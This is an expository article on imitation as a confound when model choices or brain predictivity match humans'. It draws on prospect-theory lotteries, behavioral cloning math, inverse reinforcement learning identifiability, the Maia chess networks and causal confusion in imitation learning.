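# Imitation of human choice data as a confound in comparing models with human choices and brains

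## What it means for a model and a human to choose alike

For decades, psychologists and economists have recorded how people choose between gambles, between money now and more money later, and between keeping a sum and sharing it. In the past few years, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, and compared the answers. Some researchers also compare the activity inside a model with recordings from human brains. Models and people often match to some degree, but a match does not by itself show that the model wants what people want.

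Imitation is a confound for that conclusion, meaning a second cause that would produce the same result. Language models learn from text people wrote, including a good deal about what people choose and why, and developers train some models directly on the results of psychology experiments. A model that has learned to predict human choices will choose much as humans do, whether or not it shares their aims.

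### A lottery, and what lies behind the answer

For *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble offering 4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 on average, so anyone maximizing average winnings would take it, but 80% chose the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky also divided both probabilities by four, offering 3,000 with probability 0.25 or 4,000 with probability 0.2, and 65% chose the chance at 4,000.

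No fixed set of values for the sums of money explains both majority answers. If u(x) is what a sum x is worth to someone, with u(0) = 0, then choosing the certain 3,000 implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other version implies 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a certain outcome the certainty effect. Psychologists have since found the same shift between the two versions in 19 countries, usually somewhat weaker than in 1979.

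Figures like that 80% are *choice statistics*, the measurable patterns in how often people take each option and how that depends on the options, past outcomes and past choices. Other examples are the shift towards the gamble when both probabilities shrink and, in a repeated game, a habit of switching after a loss.

An *objective* is a different kind of thing. It is the set of outcomes a system's choices aim at, such that the choices would change if they stopped producing those outcomes. For a person facing the lottery the objective is presumably to have the money, perhaps along with not going home empty-handed after turning down a sure 3,000. Tell her that the 3,000 will come in banknotes no shop accepts, and her liking for the certain sum disappears. Anyone can read choice statistics off a table of answers. Objectives are harder to get at, because many different objectives would fill in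 the table the same way. (Even the human side is less clean than it looks. Kahneman and Tversky's questions were hypothetical, so their respondents reported what they would do and nobody won anything.)

### How researchers measure a match

*Behavioral agreement* is a measured match between a model's choices, or its predicted choice probabilities, and human choices on the same task. For example, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people, varying the order of the options, the gain or loss framing, and how they presented the odds. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they repeated each prompt ten times and recorded the proportion of answers for each option.

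They then compared proportions in two ways, by mean squared error and by correlation. On the lottery above, a model that takes the certain sum ten times out of ten misses the human figure by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, while one that always maximizes expected payoff has an error of 0.8² = 0.64. Correlation, calculated across all the versions, shows whether the model's proportions rise and fall where the human ones do. Ge and colleagues relied mainly on correlation, and by that measure the agreement was poor. Among seven leading commercial and open models of 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to people, at 0.42. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning correlated between 0.86 and 1 with the payoff maximizer. The human answers correlated only 0.14 with it, probably because the experimenters had picked gambles on which people choose differently from it.

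When a model gives probabilities, researchers often score it by the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice people made. Lower scores are better. Suppose 80% of people take a certain sum and 20% gamble. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the certain sum a probability of 0.8 scores 0.50, a model that gives it 0.5 scores 0.69, and a model that gives it 0.99 scores 0.93. The last model scores worst because it gives so little probability to the gamble. To score well, a model has to match the spread of human answers, which a single chooser trying only to maximize money would have little reason to do.

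How human a model looks also depends on the statistic chosen. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the gamble, as cautious people do. Yet their loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, was between 0.88 and 1.59, against about 2.25 in the classic human estimate. An effect can also match in direction but differ greatly in size. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 54 models through text versions of 13 psychology tasks, including the Stroop task, in which one names a color while ignoring a conflicting color word. Both people and models showed the Stroop effect, but conflict lowered human accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%.

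*Brain predictivity* is how well a model's internal activity, passed through a fitted linear map, predicts recorded human brain activity. For example, people listen to a story while functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers feed the same story to the model and record its activations, the numbers its units produce. For each voxel, they fit a weighted sum of those activations to the recorded signal and test it on data they held back. In a typical case, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) fitted the map on eight of nine scanner runs and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each run had served once as the test.

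Scanner data are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of a perfect correlation. Researchers therefore usually divide a model's correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the common methods put this ceiling too low in various settings, which makes the resulting score too high.

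The fitted map is a greater concern than the noise because researchers tune it to the brain data. A high score means that a weighted sum of the model's activations can predict the voxel's response. It doesn't show how the model uses the information in those activations.

In language research, models that predict the next word also predict brain responses to speech unusually well, and some neuroscientists took this as evidence that the brain, too, works by predicting the next word. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 sets of features from language-processing systems. How well a set predicted the next word correlated with how well it predicted brain responses, at 0.847. But brain prediction also correlated with how useful a set was for reconstructing the features of an English-to-German translation system, which hardly suggests that the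 listeners were translating into German. Within a single model, the late layers, which are best at predicting the next word, were worse at predicting brain responses than the middle layers. Antonello and Huth propose instead that next-word prediction is one of many ways to arrive at generally useful features of language. The "objective" in that dispute is a training objective, the quantity a learning procedure minimizes, rather than an objective in the sense used here, but inferring a common purpose from a good fit is much the same mistake.

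### Two explanations of the same match

Suppose a model matches people by taking the certain 3,000 in eight runs out of ten. The *imitation explanation* is that its developers trained it to predict records of human choices, and the *shared-objective explanation* is that it pursues the outcomes people pursue. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (January 2026) that training on human language rewards mimicry of human thinking, so it is hard to know whether a model behaves like people because of basic principles they have in common or "merely because the model has learned to imitate humans."

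A causal diagram of the problem starts with human objectives at the top. One arrow runs from them to human choices, and another to the brain activity that goes with those choices. A third arrow runs from the choices to the written record, which includes tables of experimental results, novels, advice columns and forum arguments about whether to accept a settlement. The record enters the training data, the data shape the model, and the model produces the answers at the bottom.

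Every causal link on that path can exist even if the model has no internal objective. Its answers agree with human answers because developers fitted it to human answers. The same path can also produce the match with brain activity. Brain activity and human choices vary together, and the model was fitted to those choices, so its activations can carry information about brain activity even though its training data contained no brain scans.

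The shared-objective explanation adds an objective in the model to the diagram, with an arrow to the model's choices. Training on human records might have produced this objective, so both explanations could be true of how the model developed. They differ on what produces the choice now, and on whether the model would still take the certain 3,000 if taking it no longer led to having it.

Human choices also reach the model by a second route, because after the text-prediction stage developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic questions to four families of models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the newer Claude 3 Haiku three times, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times. Questions about beliefs, which have correct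 answers, showed the opposite trend, with the larger and newer models mostly answering correctly. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that heavier use of human feedback partly explains why preferences drift towards the human pattern. If they are right, the growing resemblance reflects more fitting to human judgment, and is little evidence of whether the models have come to value the same things as people.

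### Having seen the question, having learned the pattern, sharing the aim

People who discuss these matches often run together three different things.

A model may have seen the exact test item during training. Kahneman and Tversky's lottery appears in one of the most cited papers in economics and in many textbooks, usually with the majority answer printed next to it. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3 (2020) showed the certainty effect, and cites later measurements in which such biases were smaller in GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. With an item this famous, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model weighed the options. Ge and colleagues therefore wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without duplicating them.

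New items deal with memorization, but the model may still have learned how people generally treat risks and sure things, and apply that pattern to questions it has never met. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote original scenarios for five models. In one of them, a coach picks a tactic in the last two minutes of a championship game. The models chose the riskiest tactic 85.6% of the time when the team was behind and 0.8% of the time when the game was tied, although the expected points were identical. A career scenario produced the reverse. When Payne replaced the story with pure mathematics, GPT-4o and o3 gave indifference as their answer every time. Payne concludes that the models acquired the bias along with the language. That seems right about the stories, but the mathematical version is weaker evidence than it looks, because o3's written working treats value as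 strictly proportional to points, and indifference is the correct answer on that assumption.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and the prize, starting at $2, doubles with every tails. The expected payoff is infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play. Similarly, 26 of the models named a finite price, with a median of $10. The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses. The cap can only make the game worse, so a person's offer should stay the same or fall. But 26 of the models followed the capped game's expected value, which is $21. The typical price therefore rose when the game got worse, so the original $10 did not come from a consistent valuation of the winnings.

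Some evidence counts against imitation as the explanation. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used a task in which people learn a nonsense adjective such as "wudsy" by sorting colored shapes and getting feedback. Such material is unlikely to resemble anything in a training set, yet the language models fitted human behavior at least as well as the best statistical models built for the task. David Badre, who chairs Brown's department of cognitive and psychological sciences and had no part in the study, told The Brown Daily Herald that this suggests the models and humans share similar underlying computations, and that the models are not merely simulating human decision makers.

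Badre may well be right, and the result makes memorized items an unlikely explanation. But ordinary text is full of general human habits of classification, so patterns learned from it could still explain the result. Similar computations would still not establish the third thing, a shared objective. Someone who predicts a friend's bets may do the same calculations as the friend without having money at stake.

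### What people conclude from a match

Claims that AI systems have human-like preferences or motives often start from a match between model and human choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes the habit of inferring human-like cognition from performance, and argues that even a correlation with neural data does not establish that a model works by the same mechanisms as the brain. Attributing human-like motives to the model requires a further inference beyond shared mechanisms.

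This step matters in practice because people have begun to let models choose goals as well as carry them out. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out that this practice assumes models share human preferences about what to pursue, which hardly anyone had checked. They compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game where the player decides which potion to work on. People gradually explored the range of potions and learned to make them, though they differed widely from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a recipe they had already found or performed poorly throughout. Even Centaur, whose developers had fitted it to human choices in psychology experiments, diverged from the human pattern. A developer who had seen only that Centaur agreed with people on set questions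 would have had little warning of how it behaved when it had to choose its own goals.

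## How training on human choices reproduces them without their objective

The most direct way to train a model on human choices is *behavioral cloning*, in which the model learns to predict the actions someone took in recorded situations. It produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits the method to Dean Pomerleau, who in 1989 trained a neural network to steer a van from camera images. Pretraining a language model on text works the same way, except that the model predicts the next word instead of an action.

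### From a record of choices to a policy

The developer starts with pairs of situations and actions. In driving, a pair is a camera image and the position of the steering wheel at that moment. In Kahneman and Tversky's lottery, the situation is the description of the two options, and the action is the option a respondent chose. The respondents supply 95 pairs with the same situation. The action is the certain sum in 76 of them and the gamble in 19.

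The network takes in a situation s and outputs a probability for each action. The training procedure computes −log π(a|s), the same penalty as in the negative log-likelihood, where π(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the recorded action a. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next situation-action pair. After many passes through the data, the developer stops training, and the network's outputs are the policy. To make the clone act, the developer either samples an action from those probabilities or always takes the most probable one.

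A record may also show what happened afterwards, such as whether the gamble paid. Cloning makes no use of this. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) writes out the probability of a whole sequence of events as a product: the chance of the first situation, times the probability of the first action, times the chance that this action leads to the second situation, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

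log P(sequence) = Σ log π(aₕ|sₕ) + constant

The constant contains everything about how actions lead to results, and it has no effect on training because it doesn't depend on the policy. Past results can still be part of a later situation. A clone that receives the last result of a repeated game can learn that people tend to switch after a loss, but it uses the loss only to predict the next choice.

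*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes behavioral cloning as assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally. A developer who wants a model that drives well needs this assumption to hold, but the training works just as well at imitating a bad driver.

### Why an exact copy gets the best score

Write p(a) for the probability that a person takes action a in some situation, and q(a) for the model's probability. The expected penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy, is −Σ p(a) log q(a). Adding and subtracting Σ p(a) log p(a) splits it in two:

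expected loss = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The first part is the entropy of human choice, which measures how unpredictable people are in that situation, and no model can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from people, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best policy under this formula, which doesn't include payoffs, is therefore the human choice distribution, errors included.

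For the lottery, with p = 0.8 for the certain sum, the entropy is 0.50 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). Three models compare as follows:

| Model's probability for the certain sum | Average winnings | Expected loss | Of which divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3,040 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3,100 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 3,198 | 3.69 | 3.19 |

The model that chooses the gamble with probability 0.99 would win the most money on average, but it has by far the highest training loss. Training on the human choices would push it towards the certain sum until it chose that sum four times in five, as people did.

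*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that minimizing this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, so with enough data the clone's behavior converges on the demonstrator's, provided the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. This convergence applies to situations like the recorded ones. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) similarly notes that imitation in general works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble old ones. In other situations, the loss does not determine what the clone does. A clone may also have learned to rely on something that accompanied the human choice without causing it, a failure known as causal confusion.

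If an option pays 3,000 in worthless banknotes, the answer of a model trained to imitate human choices depends on what its training data contained about worthless money. The model can work out what each option is worth if that helps it predict people's choices, but preferring the more valuable option when people don't doesn't lower its loss.

### A crowd can look like one indecisive person

People might choose a certain sum over a gamble 80% of the time for at least two reasons. Each person might choose the certain sum four times out of five, or 80 people in 100 might always choose it and the other 20 never. Without names attached, the pooled answers are identical in both cases, so a model trained on them will be too. Over ten trials it will gamble about twice, like a single noisy chooser, even if each person in the data always chose the same way. If the data include names or each person's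 earlier answers, the model can learn to tell the two groups apart.

Pooling can even create preferences that no member of the crowd holds. Suppose a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The clone's most likely choices therefore form a cycle, and anyone trying to infer its values from them would find no ranking that fits.

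Pooling cannot explain the certainty effect. If each person had assigned a fixed value to each sum, people would have split the same way in both versions of the lottery, however much their values differed. A clone trained on both versions would also reproduce the effect.

### Many objectives fit the same choices

Economists and computer scientists have long tried to work backwards from choices to the objective behind them. They often assume a softmax rule, under which someone takes better options more often but not always. If u(a) is what option a is worth to the chooser, the probability of taking it is

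P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(b))

where the sum runs over all the options b, and β is the chooser's sensitivity to differences in worth. At β = 0 the choice is random. At a large β the chooser nearly always takes the best option.

With two options, the choice probability depends only on the product of the sensitivity β and the difference in worth, and a probability of 0.8 requires that product to be ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The chooser could value the certain sum more by 1.39 with a sensitivity of 1, or by 2.77 with a sensitivity of 0.5. It could also value the gamble more by 1.39 with a sensitivity of −1, which means it tends to pick the option it values less. These three cases are equally consistent with the lottery data, and so is a population in which 80% of people always choose the certain sum and the rest always choose the gamble.

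Longer tasks are worse. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, from behavior that maximizes it. They characterized all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and the set is large. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, if a person always takes action a₁, a list of rewards R fits whenever

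(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Here P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The condition requires a₁ to lead to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Setting every reward to zero satisfies it, because all states then have equal value. To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell favored small rewards and rewards that make the observed action much better than the next-best one. These preferences are reasonable, but they come from the analyst rather than the data.

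Noisy choices reveal more about a person's objective than noiseless ones, because they show how often the person takes second best, but they still don't determine it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes a softmax chooser of known sensitivity and proves that, for any assignment of long-run values to states, some reward function reproduces the policy exactly. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n remain free. The policy therefore doesn't show how much someone wants a thing for itself and how much for what it leads to. For example, a chess player who keeps capturing pawns may enjoy capturing them or may be doing it to win.

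*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited observations. The lottery illustrates one result. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning is worth 0.8w + 0.2l, where w is the worth of winning and l the worth of losing. Someone with w = 1 and l = 0 values it at 0.8, as does someone with w = 0 and l = 4, who hopes to lose. The two will choose alike whenever they are offered this gamble against the same alternatives. If the odds change to even, the gamble's value falls to 0.5 for the first person and rises to 2 for the second.

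By a general theorem, a reward function can fit all the choices in one environment and imply almost any choice in another wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed. The theorem assumes that the reward can vary with the outcome of an action, as it almost has to for lotteries. As long as the environment stays the same, mistaking one such objective for another doesn't change the predicted choices, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

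Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the chooser is rational or nearly so. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Since the planner could be anything, every reward function is compatible with every policy. They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. The simplest pairs include a zero reward with a planner that outputs the observed behavior whatever the reward is, and a reward for doing exactly what the person did with a planner that seeks immediate reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimize it instead of maximizing it gives another pair that fits the behavior and is about as complex.

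They prove that these degenerate pairs are simple, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complex, but call this a plausible conjecture. They point, for example, to the amount of detail needed to specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's price for chocolate or for wine. The pair with a zero reward also fairly describes a behavioral clone, which is a stored way of behaving with no objective attached.

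### Maia, a chess network that learned to play like people

Chess allows a large-scale test because the players' objective is obvious, computers can grade each move, and websites keep the games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) used the design of AlphaZero, a program that had learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, to build Maia, which they trained to predict the next move in human games. Maia consists of nine networks, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525.

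Each network takes as input the position and the last six moves by each side. It outputs the move it predicts is most likely, without searching ahead. The networks also learned to predict who would win the human games, but they didn't use this prediction to choose moves.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then measured how often each program picked the move the human had played, in about 500,000 positions per rating band. For comparison, they used Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches ahead and scores positions by rules, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. They left out opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

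| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, from 1100-rated games | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, from 1500-rated games | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, from 1900-rated games | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 5 moves deep | 35.4% | 1900 |

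Each Maia network was best at predicting the moves of players near the skill level it was trained on, and did worse on players further above or below that level. Stockfish with a shallow search plays worse chess, but it still matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest version predicted even beginners better than most of the shallow versions did. A weakened engine evidently makes different mistakes from people. Maia predicted human moves of nearly every quality better than Leela did, including serious blunders.

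Leela reached its 46% match with human moves without learning from any human games. Training to win is enough to produce a fair amount of agreement with other players who are trying to win, particularly where one move is obviously best. Maia's additional agreement, especially on blunders, suggests copying. Letting Maia search ahead, as AlphaZero does to find strong moves, lowered its match with people by 5 to 10 percentage points. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman level. A Maia network trained on the same number of games by human beginners learned to play like a club beginner.

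Later versions of Maia copy people more closely. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, against 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original on the same test. GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7%. Monroe and colleagues also trained the same basic architecture on games that Leela had played against itself, and the resulting network helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. That network also learned by supervised prediction, so a model trained to imitate can still play well. The two models played so differently because one had learned to copy people and the other a chess engine.

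A network trained to imitate people reproduces more of what they do when it is given more of the information they had. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gave a network the players' clock readings as well as the board. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 when a player was very short of time. The comparison is a little unfair because Maia-3 had not trained on moves made under such time pressure, but shuffling the clock readings lowered the new network's score by 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Networks can also learn an individual player's style. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work that improved the match with one player by 4 to 5 points through further training on at least 5,000 of that player's games. It also describes a more recent method that needs about 20 games.

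In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that imitates human chess moves makes human mistakes because it lacks the chess knowledge to avoid them. They studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input, and collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy.

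Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal activity into moves, to pick the best move. On positions held back from training, accuracy at the lowest rating settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of that could be new learning in the final layer, but most of the improvement carried over to the low settings when they trained the layer only on activity from the highest setting. So at a low setting, the network's internal activity contains most of the information needed to find the best move. A player trying to win would use that information, but the network still plays the blunder because players of that rating tend to play it.

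### Would a richer record settle the matter?

A person's choices in a single lottery, or even a single game, are too little evidence to identify their objective. Watching them choose in thousands of varied situations could rule out the more unusual possibilities, just as changing the odds was enough to identify the gambler who hoped to lose.

Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can change which actions lead to which states, and observe the same agent under each arrangement, can recover the agent's reward function as fully as theoretically possible in a small number of experiments. Cao and colleagues proved that choices from only two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determine the reward function up to a constant, provided it is the same in both cases.

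These results, however, require a good deal of knowledge that doesn't come from the choices. The objective must stay the same across environments. The analyst must know the chooser's beliefs about the odds and the rule that turns objectives into choices, such as maximization, or softmax with a known positive sensitivity. The record must also come from one person or from people who want the same things.

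Relaxing a single requirement can again leave several reward functions that fit the same choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treated the discount rates as unknown. In a toy task with two demonstrators, every pair of rates tried had a reward function that reproduced both policies, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as well known that the standard rules linking rewards to choices are wrong in most applications. People also improve with practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) found guarantees for inferring what a learner wants in some settings and proved that none are possible in others.

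No amount of choice data can rule out that a chooser's values are the reverse of what they seem, because a chooser with every value reversed who reliably picks what it values least would behave the same way in every environment. This hardly matters for people. Nobody seriously doubts that those who take the 3,000 want the money, and Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Given those assumptions, a rich record of choices narrows down human objectives considerably.

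A varied record of human choices might also change what a clone learns. Ng and Russell argued that a reward function describes a task more compactly than a policy does and carries over better to new situations. A network that has to predict people in very many situations may therefore come to represent their objectives. But it can use those representations to predict people without being guided by the objectives itself, much as Maia-2 represents the threat and still plays the blunder.

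The theorems can't show that a clone pursues a reward, because they assume that choices come from pursuing one and then work out which one. That assumption is fair for people, but whether it holds for clones is the point in dispute. A perfect clone makes the same choices as people, with the same frequencies, in every situation the record covers, so the same method would recover the same reward function from both, whether or not the clone was pursuing a reward.

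## How an imitator can rely on the wrong cause

A real clone, unlike a perfect one, learns from a limited record. In that record, several features of a situation may predict a person's next action about equally well, even though only some of them caused it. A clone that relies on a feature that didn't cause the action can score well on recorded choices but fail once it acts for itself.

### The brake light on the dashboard

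*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two self-driving cars trained by behavioral cloning. One network's input images show the view through the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. This network learns to brake when the light is on. The other network gets the same images with the dashboard masked, and learns to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes.

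This is *causal confusion*. The light predicts braking because a driver who was braking a moment ago usually still is. That correlation holds in any recording of the human driver, including those held back for testing, so the usual test doesn't reveal the mistake. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light, which no longer carries any information about the road.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks from reward. For each task, the researchers trained two identically designed clones on the same demonstrations, but also gave one of them the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. As the number of demonstrations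 grew, the scores of the clones without the extra input approached the demonstrator's. The clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra symbol predicted held-out moves better than the other clone but played worse.

They also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network received the car's recent path and another did not. The network that received the path predicted held-out driving better (0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better). But it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

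Misleading cues can occur naturally in the training data. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), an imitator trained on ordinary Pong screens depended on the displayed score and played badly when the researchers covered it. An imitator trained with the score covered played well whether or not the score was visible.

### Why the record alone may not reveal the cause

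For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the demonstrator's action. The two inputs the demonstrator used gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits. The previous action, which the demonstrator ignored, gave 0.65 bits, more than the weaker of the two real causes. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still adds information once the preceding state and action are known. In this simulation the past fully determines the present state, so all three inputs added less than 0.03 bits, and the test would have ruled out the real causes along with the false one.

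"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes using interventions to identify the right causes. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The method trains one network while blanking out a random subset of inputs each time, so that the network learns a policy for every subset. It then searches for the best subset, either by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the policies disagree most or by letting the policies act and comparing their total rewards.

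Comparing rewards identified the right inputs for MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. In Pong, the selected inputs included the ball and the paddles but not the symbol. Asking the demonstrator questions helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. Both methods add information that the recordings lacked. De Haan and colleagues had validated them only in fairly simple simulations.

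A less demanding approach is to hide whole objects from the network at random during training, so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports that this raised the mean score from 73% to 106% of human level across 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen. The median rose only from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the gain.

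### Repeating the last action

The false cue is often the previous action, according to Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every moment except the one when the driver moves off. When the policy drives by itself, it waits at the light forever. Wen and colleagues expect this *copycat problem* wherever the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the last action from what it observes. Two consecutive camera frames may be enough to do so.

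They looked for it in six simulated robots, whose clones saw joint positions at two successive moments but not joint speeds. They then trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks the clone was more predictable than the demonstrator, and the squared error was about 3 to 38 times smaller. The clones that were most predictable relative to their demonstrators also tended to get the lowest rewards. A cloned two-legged walker averaged a reward of 592, compared with the demonstrator's 2,428, and fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement. Some clones of a running robot never started moving.

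In five of the six tasks, clones that saw two successive moments still outscored clones that saw only one. Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the harmful part of the history. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the clone's internal activity, and trained the clone to prevent this, while letting it keep any information about the previous action that the next action would also reveal.

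On Hopper, this treatment increased the clone's squared error in predicting the demonstrator's next action about tenfold, but raised its reward from 293 to 683, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. Ranking the two clones by how well they predicted the demonstrator's actions would therefore have favored the untreated clone, which earned less reward.

### A choice that reverses every ten trials

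The same thing can happen in a psychology experiment. A person repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, and the payoffs swap every ten trials without warning. After each swap, she goes unpaid once, switches on the next trial, and keeps choosing that option until the next swap, so she wins on 90% of trials.

Suppose a participant repeats her last choice on 90% of trials and switches only in response to changes in the payoffs. A model that always predicts repetition matches her on 90% of trials but is wrong whenever she switches. If the model gives repetition a probability of 0.9, its average negative log-likelihood is 0.33 per trial, against 0.69 for guessing. It therefore appears to fit her behavior reasonably well, even though it ignores the payoffs.

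| Model | Agreement on all trials | Agreement when she switches | Trials won when playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last choice | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Switches after a loss, but slips at random 15% of the time | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| Switches every ten trials by counting | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Switches after a loss | 100% | 100% | 90% |

When the copycat plays alone, it repeats its own last choice, so it never switches and it wins half the time. The model with random slips follows the payoffs and wins far more often, but it agrees with the person less, so average agreement wrongly ranks it below the copycat.

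Even perfect agreement with human choices would not show that a model uses the payoffs. If the options swap every ten trials, a model that counts to ten can predict every switch without using them. If the options swapped every seven trials instead, that model would win only half the time in the long run, while a model that switches after a loss would win six times in seven.

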